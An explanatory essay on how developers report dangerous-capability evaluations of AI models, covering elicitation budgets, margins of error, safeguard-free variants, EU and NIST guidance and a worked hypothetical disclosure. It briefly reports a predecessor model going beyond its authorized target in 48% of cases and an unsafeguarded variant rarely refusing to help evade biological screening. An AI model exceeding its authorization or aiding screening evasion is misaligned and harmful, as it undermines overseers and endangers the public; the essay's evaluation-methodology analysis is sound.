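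The summary explains why Anthropic discounted one result. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (models score close to the maximum) and because the targets were simulated people. The simulated targets are a good reason for doubt, since real people may be harder to influence. Saturation is a weaker reason because, although it may mean the test was too easy, it also means the test can't measure how far above the threshold the model is. A developer that discounts a worrying score because of the test conditions should be equally willing to discount a reassuring one.

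The sample size can matter as much as the budget. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. If each result counted once, as right or wrong, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Readers can calculate this because OpenAI disclosed the number of results.

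The same applies to a score of zero. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model, reports that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for its predecessor. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 1,000 runs without misbehavior, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

Readers also need to know which version of a model the testers used. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade screening, one of the checks meant to stop biological misuse. An early variant, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every time, as did every variant with the full production safeguards. A refusal rate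 for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore be close to zero or 100%, depending on the variant.

### What the guidance requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to document their adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail. Developers who sign it commit to serious elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. They should match what a realistic misuser could achieve, for example by adjusting the inference compute, the tools and the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way. Anthropic lists the Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

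However, the detailed report the Code requires goes to the EU's AI Office, so a developer can meet all its elicitation duties and still publish a score with no supporting detail.

US federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and controlling for cost, because more reasoning effort can inflate a score. This inflation is a problem when comparing two products, but for a danger test the score at high effort is usually more relevant. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft also covers stopping conditions and agents' budgets in tokens, time and money. NIST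 has separately published a statistical method for calculating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and demonstrated it on 22 models.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, issued best practices in July that include experiments on elicitation. But the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other guides. Budgets matter most for agents, and deciding that a score is "below the threshold" requires interpretation, so a developer could follow the document closely and still make a poorly supported claim.

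STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, comes closer to what is needed. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, proposes a card for every scored task that records the exact version of the test, the output-token budget, the text-generation settings and the policy on random seeds. Each task gets its own card because tasks within the same benchmark can use different prompts and scoring rules. The cards resemble the full disclosure report for a storage benchmark, except that no auditor has to certify them.

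### Scores with a second number

Some published scores already come with a time or a cost. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If the score is the share of tasks completed, dividing the time by the score gives 55 minutes per completed task for Astra and 114 for Sol. By that measure, Astra completes about twice as many tasks per hour, which an employer could not learn from the scores alone.

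Costs can change a conclusion even more than times can. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Fowler and colleagues found that the best single model scored 40.8% at $2.61 per task, and that perfect selection among models would match this score at $0.25 per task. A real selector would save less, but a misuser with a fixed budget might still be able to afford several times as many attempts as they could with the best model alone.

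Adding a speed figure to the score is enough to rank two models when one is both more accurate and faster, as in the OSWorld comparison. If the more accurate model were slower, a buyer would need results at several time limits.

### A bare claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that "the model scores 40%, below the danger threshold". The test, the model and the results here are invented. With the missing conditions, the announcement might read:

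> We tested the model without safeguards on 50 hacking tasks, four times each, at its highest effort setting. It had a command line but no debugger, and could use up to 2 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts (40%, with a margin of error of 12 points) and solved 27 of the 50 tasks (54%) at least once. Another 60 attempts (30%) ran out of tokens. Each attempt cost at most $19. The danger threshold of 50% is the median score of security specialists who had eight hours per task.

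The 54% of tasks solved at least once could reverse the decision. That share is above the threshold, and it is the relevant score for an attacker who can keep trying until a break-in works. The developer could calculate it from the original 200 attempts.

Almost any model will pass a threshold if the tester allows enough attempts, so the number of attempts should depend on what an attacker could afford. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with 1.9 million input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens costs about $19. Eight hours of a specialist's time, at an illustrative $100 an hour, costs $800, which would pay for about 40 attempts, so four attempts is low by that standard.

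The threshold also needs a stated budget. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) gives the example of RE-Bench, which compares AI agents and human experts at stated time budgets. Here the specialists had eight hours, while almost a third of the model's attempts ended because it ran out of tokens. If all 60 of those attempts had succeeded with more tokens, the score would have been 70%. They probably wouldn't all have succeeded, but the developer can't rule out a score above 50% without letting them continue. If only 5% of attempts had run out, the score could have reached at most 45%, so a larger budget would have mattered much less.

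The other items matter less in this example. The margin of error puts the true score between 28% and 52%, so the true score is probably below the threshold for single attempts. The test ran without safeguards, so refusals didn't lower the score much, if at all. The missing debugger may have lowered it, but nobody can tell by how much without another test.

### What fuller reporting costs

Most of the added items cost almost nothing to report because the developer's logs already contain them. Repeating the 60 unfinished attempts with 20 million tokens each would cost more, at most $11,520 at the prices above. The human comparison is the most expensive item. Paying one specialist for eight hours on each of the 50 tasks would cost $40,000, and a reliable median would need several specialists per task. A developer of a leading model can afford this for a few important tests, but probably not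 for every benchmark in a 200-page card. A university group might not be able to afford it at all.

Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold token budgets and costs. Once a model is on sale, competitors can run it and count the tokens themselves. There is a stronger case for withholding private test questions, which lose their value if they end up in training data, and scaffolding that took engineers months to build.

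The risk of helping misusers also depends on what is disclosed. Reporting that the model had four attempts and 2 million tokens gives an attacker very little, but describing the prompts and tools that raised a biological score could amount to giving instructions. Developers could publish the budgets and show the prompts only to regulators and outside evaluators. The public would then be unable to check part of the result, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for biological tests.

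Finally, a risk tier can give many readers the single answer they need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI systems and rated the related model GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. A company executive may need only the tier, but an outside evaluator who wants to challenge it needs the conditions behind each score. If a developer has room for just one more number next to a low score, the best choice is probably the share of attempts that ran out of budget, because even a hurried reader can see from a large share that the model might have scored higher.
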